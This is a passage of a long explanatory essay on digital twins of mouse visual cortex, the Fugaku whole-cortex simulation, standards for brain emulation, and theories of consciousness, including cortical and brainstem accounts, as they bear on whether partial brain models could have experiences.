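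Similarity of features and similarity of location both predicted whether an axon and a dendrite would run close together. Among pairs that did, those with similar features formed synapses more often. Similarity of location made no difference, except in some connections involving V1, where it went with slightly fewer synapses. Pairs with similar features also had larger synapses and were more likely to have several, while location had no detectable effect on either. An axon may first grow towards the right part of the visual map, and experience may then strengthen its synapses with neurons that respond to the same features. Ding and colleagues favour a mechanism of this sort.

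Two neurons that receive synapses from the same neuron also resemble each other more than they would if each only resembled that neuron. This was true of three of the four types of connection within and between areas.

To find out what the wiring might be for, the researchers trained an artificial network of 1,000 units to recognise handwritten digits. The network developed a like-to-like pattern on its own. Removing the like-to-like connections damaged its performance more than removing random connections of the same strength. This makes it plausible that the pattern helps mice to see, though nobody has yet removed the equivalent connections in a mouse.

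The rule's effects are reliable but small. Ding and colleagues report a correlation of 0.032 between two neurons' signal correlation and the size of the synapses between them, which would account for about 0.1% of the variation in size. That figure is hard to reconcile with the significance level they give for the same result, which would require a correlation of about 0.12 across 6,608 pairs. Even a correlation of 0.12 would account for only a little over 1% of the variation, so what two neurons respond to is a very weak predictor of the size of any synapse between them.

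A different kind of measurement gives somewhat larger numbers. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* measures how closely the activity of two neurons varies together across repeated showings of the same stimulus. Similarity of responses explains about 10% of the variation in this shared activity for neurons in the same area and about 5% for neurons in different areas. Overlap of receptive fields explains about 6% and 3%, respectively. Location matters for shared activity, but this needn't contradict the wiring result, because activity can spread through many neurons and location helps determine which axons and dendrites meet at all.

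There is also reason to think the wiring study understates the rule. Even among the axons that proofreaders had followed most thoroughly, the median neuron had 43% of its branch endings marked as untraceable, not counting those cut off at the edge of the tissue. Some pairs counted as unconnected must therefore be connected, which makes the connected and unconnected groups look more alike than they are. A more serious limitation is that all the wiring comes from excitatory neurons in one mouse.

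*Functional bipartite invariance* repeats the comparison using MEIs and the varied sets of exciting images, with 19 sending neurons and 570 partners in the upper layers of V1. Connected neurons again had more similar preferences than neighbours that came close without connecting. In the same layers, Ding and colleagues had found no significant effect when they compared only neurons' preferred edge angles. A model's richer description can therefore reveal structure that a standard laboratory measure misses. But both studies used the same mouse, and repeating the comparison in another animal would be a much better test.

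Ding and colleagues treat the twin as a black box and warn that its internal quantities may not mean what they seem to. For example, the locations it assigns to neurons tend to lie closer to the centre of the monitor than those from standard tests. When the researchers ran the standard test on the twin itself, the resulting locations agreed well with those measured in the living animals, and the wiring results held with either set of locations. They still recommend new animal experiments whenever anyone uses the twin with an unfamiliar kind of stimulus.

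### A human twin and a mouse in a box

Two projects announced in late 2026 use the term "digital twin" for something rather different. Stanford University's initiative aims to model the whole human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years and train a foundation model on it. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife, Mary, and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are paying for the project. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

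The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another area of mental life to a single model. In the first round, people watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. Each person does this in two kinds of scanner. A 7-tesla MRI machine, more powerful than those in most hospitals, shows where brain activity changes, and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's faint magnetic fields, shows when it changes to within milliseconds.

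The amount of data is a good reason to expect progress. There are about 140 hours per person, and the total is over ten times what TRIBE v2 had. TRIBE v2 was still improving with more data. The tasks are also more varied than watching films.

The Transmitter reports open questions about whether the project is feasible and how useful its model would be. The team records each person with the two scanners one after the other, so no recording captures both the precise location and timing of the same activity, and the model has to infer how they fit together. Each point in an MRI scan also combines signals from many thousands of neurons. A successful model could show which areas take part in a memory judgment, in what order, and how people differ, but it could not reveal a wiring rule like the one in mouse cortex. The institute hopes to guide personal treatment for brain disorders. To do that,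 the model would have to predict how a treatment would affect a patient, which is hard to learn from recordings of people watching and describing scenes.

Exin, a company in San Francisco, took almost the opposite approach and studied one mouse over three nights. The fullest account, *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, draws on a post by Exin's chief executive, Gabriel Ocana-Santero. The company put the mouse in a box with four screens and a sound system. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 received the animal's brain waves, the electrical activity of its muscles, readings from a motion sensor and video from above. The agent chose what the mouse saw and heard, within safety limits such as a ban on rapid flashing that could cause seizures.

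In each round the agent simulated the mouse's reaction, ran the real trial, compared the two reactions and updated its model. It completed 2,185 trials on the third night. Ocana-Santero reports that the predictions improved every night but that it remains very hard to predict a single reaction or the reaction to a new kind of stimulus.

The experiment shows that an AI agent can run the whole cycle of prediction and testing on a living animal. It provides much less evidence about the value of the resulting twin. More data would probably have improved the predictions even if the agent had chosen its stimuli at random, and a mouse may also become more predictable as it gets used to a box. To show that the agent's choices helped, Exin would need to compare its model with one fitted to the same number of random trials, preferably in several mice. The twin also can't show what any single neuron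 responds to, because brain waves are the summed activity of many neurons.

An agent of this kind could be more useful when combined with a neuron-level model. Inception loops already alternate between model and animal, and much of the work in between is fitting models and choosing the next stimuli.

### Questions that need more than one region

The visual cortex twin's successes all concern what neurons respond to and how those responses relate to anatomy. The twin cannot be used to study several large parts of neuroscience.

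**Learning.** The twin's parameters stay fixed once researchers have fitted it, so it responds to a clip in the same way however often they show it. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists to Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) describes a digital twin as something that would keep the original brain's ability to learn and adapt. The mouse twin does not meet that standard. Experience may explain the wiring result by strengthening synapses between neurons with similar features, but to check this, researchers would need to watch synapses change in animals as they learn. They can't simulate the process in the twin because it has no synapses between its neurons.

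**Motivation and decisions.** Hunger, thirst and fear can affect the twin's predictions only if they change the mouse's running speed or pupil size. A hungry mouse and a frightened one may both have wide pupils, and the model has no measure of hunger or fear to distinguish them. It also leaves out the brain areas involved in weighing what the mouse sees against what it wants. Ding and colleagues suggest adding more behavioural measurements to future twins, which could show how a task changes activity in visual cortex. Explaining why a mouse chose to turn left would still require a model of the other regions involved.

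A digital twin of visual cortex outputs a list of neural activities. To simulate the whole animal's behaviour, researchers have to add motor circuits and a body, or a substitute for them. The resulting behaviour depends partly on these additions, so it is weak evidence about visual cortex.

Many psychiatric drugs act in several parts of the brain, and some change the output of brainstem neurons whose axons reach most of the cortex. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex contains no drug receptors and no brainstem, so researchers can't use it to simulate how these drugs act. They could fit a new twin to recordings from the visual cortex of treated mice, but it would describe the drug's effect on vision without having predicted it.

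Models built from biological equations do better in principle. Zhang (2026), in *覆盖十六个国家十八岁至百岁参与者，近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建*, reports that an international team has built one for each of 6,986 people in 16 countries. Each model links 90 brain regions. The team adjusted each model's settings until its simulated MRI signal resembled the person's resting scan, then used it to estimate properties such as the balance between excitation and inhibition. The settings differed between healthy people and people with dementia. Researchers could alter the signalling of glutamate or GABA, the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory transmitters, and see how the model responds. But the team has not yet tested whether the models predict how a person changes over time or after treatment, so they are not ready to be used for choosing drugs.

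Premise 4 is therefore too strong. A region-level model may provide most of the value of a whole emulation for studying how a sensory area represents the world, and it has the large advantage of already existing. It provides little of that value for studying learning, motivation and most of psychiatry. Larger partial models could provide more, but mainly by adding the regions and bodily signals that make premises 1 to 3 harder to defend.

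### Fewer animals or more recordings

Andreas Tolias, a senior member of the team behind the mouse twin, told Stanford Medicine that with a very accurate model "you can do a lot more experiments". Many people also hope that brain models will spare animals, but his statement leaves open how many mice laboratories will use.

Using a digital twin can save hours of animal experiments on a single question. Showing a mouse the 250 clips from the wiring study ten times each would take about seven hours, or seven sessions. The twin required no sessions with the mouse, and by then it was the only option, because the mouse was dead and its brain had been sliced. The data are public, so other laboratories can use the same animal's twin to study new questions. Models can also help researchers discard weak ideas before they operate on anyone.

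Building and checking the models also requires animals. The twin's shared core used recordings from eight mice, and OmniMouse used recordings from 73. Ding and colleagues used another ten mice to check the twin's predictions. Each of the ten had surgery to open a window in its skull, then sat through recordings with its head held still. Because data now limit such models more than network size does, every group in the field has a reason to record more. Modeling learning, hunger and fear would require new recordings for each, and some would be harder on the animals than watching films.

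A good model probably reduces the number of mice needed to answer each question about vision, but the total number used could rise or fall. It is more likely to fall if laboratories share recordings and ethics boards ask applicants to try an existing model first. Human imaging projects such as Stanford's rely on volunteers, but they can't replace experiments that need recordings from single neurons. Anyone who favours partial emulation because it avoids suffering should also count the mice used in experiments, since the case that a mouse can suffer is far stronger than the case that its digital twin can.

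## Predicting a brain region and emulating it

Emulation copies the mechanism behind a result as well as the result. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, explain this with a comparison to weather forecasting. A forecaster can predict tomorrow's rain from the statistics of recent weather or from a detailed model of moving air, and both forecasts may be right. The digital twin of mouse visual cortex predicts neural activity well. Whether it also copies the mechanism affects what scientists can learn from it and, on many views of consciousness, how seriously to take the idea that it could have experiences.

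### The minimum for an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will probably make something up, because a diary contains far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there wasn't one.

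If an experimenter silences one neuron in a living mouse, the neurons it connects to lose an input, their activity changes, and the change can spread. Setting the same neuron's value to zero in the twin leaves every other prediction the same, because the modelled neurons send no signals to one another. Wang and colleagues fitted the twin to match responses to video, which it can do without the connections that produce those responses in a cortex.

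The phrase "chosen level of detail" can make the definition of emulation too loose. Linssen and Koene explain that a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered eleven levels, from individual molecules up to a whole population of neurons described by one equation. At a coarse enough level, such as "video goes in and neural activity comes out", the twin counts as an emulation of visual cortex, and so does anything else with the same outputs.

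Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) close the loophole by setting a minimum, which they call a minimal brain emulation. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies their full survey, the model must cover nearly all the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of its synapses, include diverse cell types, and run at the timescale of spikes. Its neurons must be at least point neurons, which fire spikes but have no shape, so all their inputs arrive in one place. The website also defines "whole brain" as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, which is stricter than the survey's threshold of 90% of neurons.

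Schons (2025) sets a stricter standard in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*. He reserves the term "biologically faithful" for models whose connections also grow and disappear, whose neurons have a realistic shape, and which include neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how large groups of neurons behave. He also requires a virtual body, so a model of an isolated region could never qualify, however good it was.

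The survey grades models from 0 to 3 on several dimensions, seven of which concern how a model represents the brain. The scores below come from applying that scale to the twin and are not Zanichelli and colleagues' own.

| Dimension | Minimum for an emulation | The digital twin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Accurate map of synapses (3) | No synapses between modelled neurons | 0 |
| Share of neurons | Roughly the whole brain (2) | Parts of four visual areas, about 0.1% of the brain's neurons | 0 |
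| Cell types | Some diversity, such as several kinds of inhibitory neuron (2) | One kind of output unit, fitted only to excitatory neurons | 0 |
| Plasticity | No requirement | Parameters stay fixed after fitting | 0 |
| Neuron model | Point neurons that spike (2) | Activity levels without spikes | 1 |
| Neuromodulation | No requirement | No chemical signals | 0 |
| Timing | Timescale of spikes (2) | Steps of 33 milliseconds, from images about 150 milliseconds apart | 1 |

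A more generous marker could raise a few of these scores. The twin covers parts of several areas, which might justify a 1 for its share of neurons. Its eight numbers for running and pupil size capture some effects of arousal, which neuromodulators help produce, but the twin doesn't include the neuromodulators themselves.

It may be fairer to judge the twin only against the patch of cortex that the researchers recorded, since it models one region and not the whole brain. By that standard, it includes a much larger share of the neurons, although it still has no inhibitory cells. It would fail every other requirement, so it is a very good simulation rather than an emulation.

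### What happens inside the twin

A model could lack synapses and spikes and still process images in roughly the same stages as a mouse. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues checked whether the twin does this by treating its artificial units as if they were neurons in an animal. They published a first analysis, *Manifolds and Modules*, in 2025 and a fuller one, *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, in January 2026.

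Bertram and colleagues gave the twin 88 short sequences of stripes, dots and lines drifting in eight directions. Other researchers had already recorded neurons in the retina and V1 of real mice while the animals saw similar patterns. In each layer they examined, Bertram and colleagues sampled 2,000 units, 50 from each of 40 feature maps. A feature map is a sheet of units that all apply the same filter to different parts of the image.

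They then compared the layers with the real neurons on whether a layer's overall activity separates one kind of pattern from another, which units respond alike, and how the whole layer's activity develops over a trial.

The encoder, the convolutional network that processes the video first, was unlike the retina. Activity in the retina already separates the patterns clearly, but the encoder's first layer mixed them up. Many encoder units responded strongly to every pattern, and the retina has no such cells. Bertram and colleagues traced these units to padding, the artificial border that a convolutional network adds around an image so that its filters can reach the edges. The units disappeared when they sampled only from the centre of each map. They kept the edges in their main analysis because the artefact is present whenever the twin runs.

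The recurrent stage, an LSTM that combines visual features over time, most resembled visual cortex. Its units responded most strongly to particular directions of motion, as many V1 neurons do, and the layer's activity followed a different path for each kind of pattern. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* scores each stage by averaging four standard measures of similarity to real neurons. Against V1, the encoder layers scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the recurrent stage scored 0.53. The recurrent stage was also the best match for the retina, at 0.40, while no encoder layer exceeded 0.33. The order of the twin's stages therefore doesn't match that of the mouse's visual system, because the recurrent stage resembles the retina more than the earlier encoder layers do.

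In the readout, the late stage where the twin picks out features at each neuron's location, units fell into clusters, nearly all of which came from a single feature map each. Units within a cluster behaved almost identically, whereas real cells of one type vary. The twin produces realistic predictions by adding up large numbers of these uniform features. The predicted neurons form a smooth continuum of responses, as in V1, but too many of them respond with a brief burst that fades. The readout scored 0.38 against V1, and the final predictions scored 0.48.

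The predictions resemble V1 less than an intermediate stage does, which is odd because Wang and colleagues trained them to match visual cortex. Part of the reason may be that the comparison data came from other mice watching other stimuli. The four measures are also imperfect. One gave the encoder's first layer a misleadingly high score because repeating stripes produce repeating activity in almost any filter. None of the four detected a clear mismatch between V1 and the recurrent stage in how individual units respond over time. The scores are better for ranking the twin's stages than for judging how closely any of them resembles mouse V1.

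Bertram and colleagues call the twin "partial" because it learned the mapping from video to activity reasonably well but processes the video differently from the brain. They studied only one model, but an experiment on a family of smaller twins suggests that the problem is general.

*Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (May 2026) compares eight models of V1 trained on the same recordings from three mice running freely in an arena. The models differ only in the network that first processes each video frame. After training, the researchers froze each model and tested how easily a simple classifier could extract information from its internal activity. Two of the models predicted neural activity about equally well, with correlations of 0.527 and 0.533, and the classifier could tell equally well from either whether a faint target had appeared. But when it had to choose which of eight angles a striped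 pattern was at, it was right 78% of the time with one model and 61% with the other, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

Still, across the eight models, better predictors tended to contain more accessible information about contrast (a correlation of 0.88) and angle (0.79). Their internal activity was also spread over more independent patterns, which made it more like activity in real V1, though no model matched it. These correlations are rough because there were only eight models, all similar in design. They suggest that training on neural data makes a model's internals somewhat more like the brain's, but not enough to make equally accurate models work alike.

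Making a twin more like cortex can even make it predict worse. The same paper describes a finding by Dario Liscai and colleagues that twins can predict single neurons well but still get the pattern across the population wrong. Adding constraints during training corrected the pattern but reduced accuracy. A laboratory that wants the highest benchmark score therefore has little reason to aim for realistic internals.

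### A whole mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In November 2025, a team from the Allen Institute, the University of Electro-Communications and other Japanese institutions announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex. They built it from databases of cell properties and of connections between areas, without training it to predict responses to stimuli. They ran it on Fugaku, a supercomputer with 158,976 nodes.

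In the twin, a neuron is a list of weights. In the Fugaku model, each of the roughly nine million neurons is a branching tree divided into hundreds of compartments. Models of this type calculate the voltage V in each compartment from an equation such as

C × dV/dt = Σ g × (V_neighbour − V) − I_channels − I_synapses + I_injected

C is the compartment's capacity to store charge, and g is how easily current flows in from a neighbouring compartment. I_channels is the current through ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms cross the cell's membrane. I_synapses is the current caused by other neurons' spikes, and I_injected is any current the experimenter adds. A spike in one neuron therefore changes the voltage in others, which may then spike themselves, so the effects of silencing a neuron would spread through the model.

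Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire (2025) that the computer took no more than 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. At that speed, a day of computing produces about 45 minutes of simulated activity. He considers this impressive because such detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time.

Each model neuron has hundreds of compartments but is still simplified. According to Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations*, the documentation for the software that ran the model, the main ion channels are all around the cell body, and a simplified artificial axon replaces the real one. Rules determine which groups of neurons connect, but the software chooses at random where on a neuron each synapse sits. The model's 26 billion synapses average about 2,900 per neuron. The mapped cubic millimetre of real visual cortex has about 4,400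 for each neuron in it, although many of those carry signals from outside the block.

On the survey's scale, the Fugaku model would score 3 for neurons and 2 for wiring based on detailed statistical rules. It probably scores 2 for cell types and at least 2 for timing, but 0 for plasticity and neuromodulation. If the target is the cortex alone, the model seems to meet every minimum requirement except an accurate map of synapses. No model could meet that requirement yet, because the largest such map of mouse cortex covers only a cubic millimetre.

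Zanichelli and colleagues stress that meeting the minimum would not show that a model is accurate, and accuracy is the Fugaku model's weakest point. Its single cells have an experimental basis. The Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* explains that modellers tune cells of this kind to reproduce the firing patterns and spikes of individual recorded neurons. But a network of realistic cells can still behave unrealistically if the wiring is wrong, and neither the Allen Institute's announcement nor Arkhipov's comments to GeekWire compare the whole network's activity with recordings from a living mouse. Arkhipov presents the result as evidence that such simulations are technically feasible, and warns that running one "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

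Researchers couldn't have given the Fugaku model the test that the twin passed. According to the documentation, the software accepts only a constant electric current as input, so they had no way to show the simulated cortex a film. Arkhipov also mentions that the model lacks detailed sensory input. The published animation shows the cortex at rest.

Researchers have tested smaller biophysical models more strictly. Schons describes a 2020 model of part of mouse visual cortex, with about 52,000 neurons, whose makers adjusted its connections until its firing matched recordings from live animals. When modellers used the Allen Institute's model of V1 to simulate the electrical signals that electrodes pick up, they matched the recordings better after adding feedback from a higher cortical area. Activity in V1 depends partly on signals from elsewhere, so an accurate model of it needs either the other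 regions or something that imitates their output.

Other teams have chosen size over detail. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a human-scale simulation of resting brain activity with and without epilepsy. The simulation has up to 100 trillion synapses and ran on the LineShine supercomputer. It has far more neurons than the Fugaku model, but they are simple point neurons, and like the Fudan simulation it takes its wiring partly from MRI. The University of Warwick's *how close are we to a digital twin human brain* presents a framework in which the fidelity a digital twin can reach depends on how complete and fine-grained the biological measurements are.

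### What has to be copied

Sandberg's rule is to assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original. The rule covers only emulations, so it gives no reason to treat the twin as if it had whatever mental properties visual cortex has. Whether the rule supports attributing mental properties to the Fugaku model depends on what produces experience.

According to functionalism, a mental state is what it is because of its causes and effects. Seeing a cat, for example, makes a mouse freeze, but it also changes what the mouse attends to, remembers and expects. Most of these effects are inside the animal, so a functionalist has to consider its internal organisation as well as its behaviour.

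On this view, the twin's resemblance to a mouse counts for very little. Its final predictions match the activity of real neurons well, but they have no effects inside the model. A neuron's activity in a cortex helps determine what other neurons do next, whereas the twin's core does all the computation and the predicted activities are only its output. The core's recurrent stage is the part most like V1, but mainly in which stimuli it separates and how its activity unfolds, which is a much weaker likeness than having the same organisation.

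This argument is about resemblance and doesn't prove that the twin has no experiences. The twin has its own internal organisation, with a memory that changes from frame to frame. A functionalist should assess it like any other network that processes video, even though it is called the digital twin of a mouse. If such networks seem very unlikely to be conscious, so does the twin.

The Fugaku model is harder to dismiss because its parts correspond to neurons and affect one another roughly as neurons do. Its slowness wouldn't rule out experience for most functionalists, because they care about the pattern of causes and effects, which is the same at 1/32 of the speed. If the model had any experience, running slowly would only mean less of it per hour of computing.

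Functionalists disagree about how detailed the copy has to be. Some think the pattern of signals among neurons is enough, which would make point neurons acceptable. Others suspect that events inside each neuron also matter, or that the slow effects of neuromodulators do, which the Fugaku model lacks. Linssen and Koene propose using tests of behaviour and skill to decide which details an emulation needs. Such tests could show that leaving out a detail makes an emulated person forgetful or clumsy, but not whether it removes experience while performance stays the same. Linssen and Koene assume that a sufficiently detailed brain simulation would have sensations, and say that defending this assumption is outside the scope of their paper.

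Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, is a stricter version of the idea that organisation matters. According to the theory, experience depends on the causal structure of the physical machine, not that of the program it runs. An ordinary computer has much the same physical structure whether it is running a brain model or a spreadsheet. On this theory, the brain-like organisation of the twin and the Fugaku model therefore doesn't make experience more likely, though it might if the same networks were built directly into specialised hardware.

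Biological views such as Anil Seth's hold that consciousness requires life, for example the way cells regulate and maintain themselves. The equations for an ion channel don't keep anything alive, so neither model meets this requirement, and adding more equations wouldn't help. Defenders of such views often point out that a simulated storm makes nobody wet, while functionalists reply that a simulated calculation is still a calculation. They disagree about whether simulating the processes behind experience would also produce experience, and brain recordings alone are unlikely to settle the question.

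Doubts about functionalism reduce the moral concern without removing it. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the right program is enough for experience and, if it is, a 2% chance that something like the Fugaku model qualifies. The overall chance that the model has experiences is then 1%. A confident supporter of the biological view who allows a 10% chance of being wrong, and accepts the same 2%, would still put it at 0.2%.

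### A table of every response

An extreme case, a lookup table, helps to separate these views. A programmer with unlimited time and storage could run the twin once on every possible ten-second clip, record all its predictions in a table and delete the twin. A computer could then respond to any clip by finding the matching row. The twin works with frames of 144 by 256 pixels at 30 frames a second. If each pixel can have any of 256 shades of grey, the number of rows would have nearly 27 million digits, compared with about 80 digits for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

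The table would have the same accuracy score as the twin and keep much of its scientific value, despite having none of its mechanism. Researchers could search it for the image that excites a neuron most, or use it to calculate which neurons respond alike. But they would lose the separate lists of features and locations that Ding and colleagues used in their wiring study, because those are inside the twin.

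In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine that stored every sensible conversation of a limited length. It could pass for an intelligent speaker, but Block argued that it had no intelligence because it only looked up its replies. Similarly, if matching outputs were enough for experience, a large enough table of a mouse's behaviour would feel whatever the mouse feels. Most people find this absurd, and functionalists can explain why. No state in the table leads to another, so nothing in it does the job that fear or hunger does in a mouse.

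The twin and the table have the same accuracy score, so the score can't be evidence of any property that one has and the other lacks. This argument doesn't rely on intuitions about the table, which we have reason to distrust because the table is too big to exist. If experience depends on internal causes, we learn almost nothing about whether a model has experiences from the fact that it predicts 60% or even 100% of a neuron's repeatable response.

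Two variations make the case less comforting. In the first, the programmer fills in the table using a detailed emulation of a mouse instead of the twin. On functionalist views, the emulation might suffer many times over while producing the rows, even though the finished table would be harmless.

In the second variation, the programmer keeps the Fugaku model's network but replaces the inside of each neuron with a table listing the neuron's output for every possible recent history of inputs. The neurons still excite and inhibit one another exactly as before. Functionalists who think the pattern among neurons is what matters must consider this system as likely to be sentient as the original, while those who think the events inside neurons matter can consider it less likely. A lookup table is therefore a reason to doubt sentience only when it replaces the level of organisation on which experience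 depends, and nobody knows which level that is.

### Why value and risk can rise together

*How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* argues that researchers who use a twin to study mechanisms, or to predict what an intervention would do, need its internals to resemble the brain's closely enough. It accepts that a model can predict well without being realistic. To make models more realistic, it recommends adding feedback to the early encoder, as in a real retina, and limiting the readout to fewer, more varied features.

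Adding drug receptors, synapses that change with learning, and connections between the modelled neurons would each make the twin more useful and raise its score as an emulation. On functionalist views, each addition would weaken the argument that the model is too unlike a brain for its resemblance to one to matter.

Some improvements make a model more useful while adding hardly any risk. More recordings would make the twin more accurate without changing its design, and a better model of the mouse's eye movements wouldn't make the twin more like a cortex in any way that matters here. Risk can also increase with little gain in usefulness. The Fugaku model already has detailed, interacting neurons, although nobody has shown that the network as a whole behaves like a mouse's cortex. A functionalist can't assume that mistakes in the wiring make it safe, because a badly wired brain might still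 have experiences, perhaps confused ones like those of the fictional Emma.

The field is moving towards greater fidelity. Arkhipov wants to simulate the whole mouse brain and eventually human brains, and estimates that a model of a macaque's six billion neurons would fit on Fugaku. In *how far are we from human brain simulation*, written for the Allen Institute, Muir (2026) says scientists could re-create a small animal's brain function within several years.

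This is a problem for the case for partial emulation. Premise 1, that a model of an isolated region is not a subject of experience, is most secure for the twin, largely because the twin is not an emulation. Premise 4 is about keeping the scientific value of emulation, much of which comes from reproducing the mechanism. The conclusion needs a single model that satisfies both premises, so an advocate cannot support the first with the twin and the fourth with something like the Fugaku model. If that model were a faithful emulation of a region, premise 1 could not rest on the claim that its internals are wrong. It would have to rest on what the region lacks without the rest of the brain.

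## Cortex, brainstem and what a brain model may contain

Most neuroscientists think experience arises in the cortex, but a minority think it arises in the upper brainstem, so a region that doesn't give rise to experience on one view may do so on the other. Premise 1, that a model of an isolated region is not a subject of experience, therefore has to be tested one region at a time. The premise is hard to judge for faithful emulations, because only a model that reproduces the causal processes inside a region is likely to have whatever experience the region supports.

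### Theories that favour the cortex

Mudrik et al. (2025) bring together proponents of five prominent theories of consciousness. Four of these (recurrent processing theory, global workspace theory, higher-order theories and integrated information theory) give the cortex the main role in humans, but they differ about how much of it a subject needs to be conscious. The fifth, predictive processing, describes the brain as constantly predicting its sensory input and is less specific about where experience arises.

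**Recurrent processing theory** requires the least of a brain model. Signals from the eyes reach V1 and spread quickly to higher visual areas. This first sweep appears to be unconscious, according to Scientific American's *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* (2026). People report seeing something only once feedback loops become active within the cortex. Victor Lamme, who developed the theory, holds that visual experience is this kind of feedback among visual areas. If he is right, a faithful emulation of those areas and their connections to each other might have visual experience, even with no other region attached.

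The digital twin of mouse visual cortex processes video first in an encoder and later in a recurrent stage, which sends no feedback to the encoder. Bertram and colleagues recommended adding this feedback to make the twin more realistic. According to Lamme's theory, it would also bring the twin a step closer to having what distinguishes conscious seeing from unconscious processing.

According to **global workspace theory**, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene developed, consciousness requires many brain regions. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, describes how systems for perception, movement, evaluation and memory compete to get information into a central workspace, which then broadcasts the winning information back to those systems and to many others. On this theory, information becomes conscious by being broadcast. A driver thinking about dinner may steer without noticing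 the road until a child steps out. The sight of the child then takes over the workspace, and the driver can brake, shout and later remember it. Dehaene gives a key role to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. An isolated visual cortex contains one of the competing systems but no workspace, so the theory implies that it would have no experiences.

**Higher-order theories** hold that a mental state is conscious only if the brain also represents that state. In Hakwan Lau's version, a second system monitors activity in the sensory areas and classifies it as a sign of something real, as imagination or as noise. You see a cat when this system classifies your cat-related activity as a sign of a real cat. Lau assigns the monitoring to prefrontal cortex, so an isolated visual cortex isn't a subject on this theory either. As Birch explains, Lau also requires the classification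 to inform the planning of an agent with beliefs and desires. Even an emulation of the whole cortex might fail that test if it had nothing to plan.

According to **integrated information theory**, a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another in a way that would be lost if the system were divided. Two neurons that excite each other are integrated, because cutting the connection changes what both do next. Separating the million light sensors in a camera would not change what any of them does, so they are not integrated. The theory's supporters expect human experience to depend on a "hot zone" at the back of the cortex, which overlaps with the higher visual areas, and they give the prefrontal cortex much less importance than Dehaene and Lau do.

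According to this theory, running a brain model on an ordinary computer adds no experience, because the integration has to be in the physical hardware, not the software. The theory therefore gives no reason to emulate only part of a brain on such a computer, since emulating the whole brain would add no experience either.

### Theories that favour the brainstem

The modern case for the brainstem began with epilepsy surgery. In *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker recounts how Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper operated on patients under local anaesthetic and kept talking to them while removing large pieces of cortex. Their 1954 book drew on 750 such operations. Patients lost particular abilities or kinds of information, but removing cortex never interrupted their consciousness, even when they lost an entire hemisphere.

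Penfield and Jasper were also interested in absence seizures, in which a person goes blank for a few seconds and then carries on, often unaware that anything has happened. When they stimulated the cortex during surgery, they accidentally set off every kind of seizure except the full pattern of an absence seizure. They concluded that a system in the upper brainstem coordinates the two hemispheres and is essential to consciousness, but they denied that this system could work without the cortex.

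Merker goes further, arguing that the upper brainstem can support a basic form of consciousness on its own and that the cortex supplies most of its detail. An animal has to choose what to act on, what to do and which need to satisfy, and each choice depends on the others. For example, a pond is a good target for a thirsty animal, but not if a predator is drinking there. Merker thinks that the upper brainstem brings these choices together so that the animal can act coherently, and that experience arises from this integration. He also thinks that consciousness depends on a specific arrangement of connections rather than a minimum amount of brain, so on his view a brainstem model's small size would not be a reason to think it lacks consciousness.

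Mark Solms and Jaak Panksepp, who emphasise affect (feelings such as hunger, fear and pleasure), trace all consciousness to the upper brainstem in *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits*. Solms told Scientific American that animals evolved feelings once they had many competing needs and had to keep deciding which was most urgent. He considers feelings conscious by nature, whereas a brain can process an image unconsciously. The April 2026 review *When does consciousness arise?* also bases consciousness on affective systems in the brainstem, and raises the possibility that a primitive form of feeling emerges in the third trimester of pregnancy.

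Marshall Devor and colleagues published the latest statement of the view, "Brainstem Theory of Consciousness", in August 2026. According to a summary by Omnicuris, a medical education site, they claim that ancient brainstem circuits generate basic feeling and that the cortex refines it. Much of their evidence concerns pain. *Searching in the wrong place*, an earlier paper from Devor's group, suggests that the cortex streams processed information to a "still-enigmatic consciousness generator", perhaps in the brainstem. If nobody knows how the generator works, modellers can't leave out just the dangerous part of it, so they would have to leave out the whole upper brainstem to be safe.

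### Children without a cortex, and patients in a coma

Hydranencephaly is a rare condition in which a child is born with fluid where most or all of the cerebral hemispheres should be. Merker doubted that these children are in an unconscious vegetative state, as doctors often classify them. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account of joining an internet group for parents and carers and reading more than 26,000 of their messages. In October 2004 he spent a week with five of the families and made four hours of video. The children, aged between ten months and five years, giggled, played with toys and reacted with emotion to what happened around them. Alan Shewmon and colleagues had earlier assessed four children with the condition and found all of them conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination.

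Merker also points out that mammals still behave purposefully after experimenters remove their cortex. This makes it less likely that the children's behaviour is peculiar to one human disorder.

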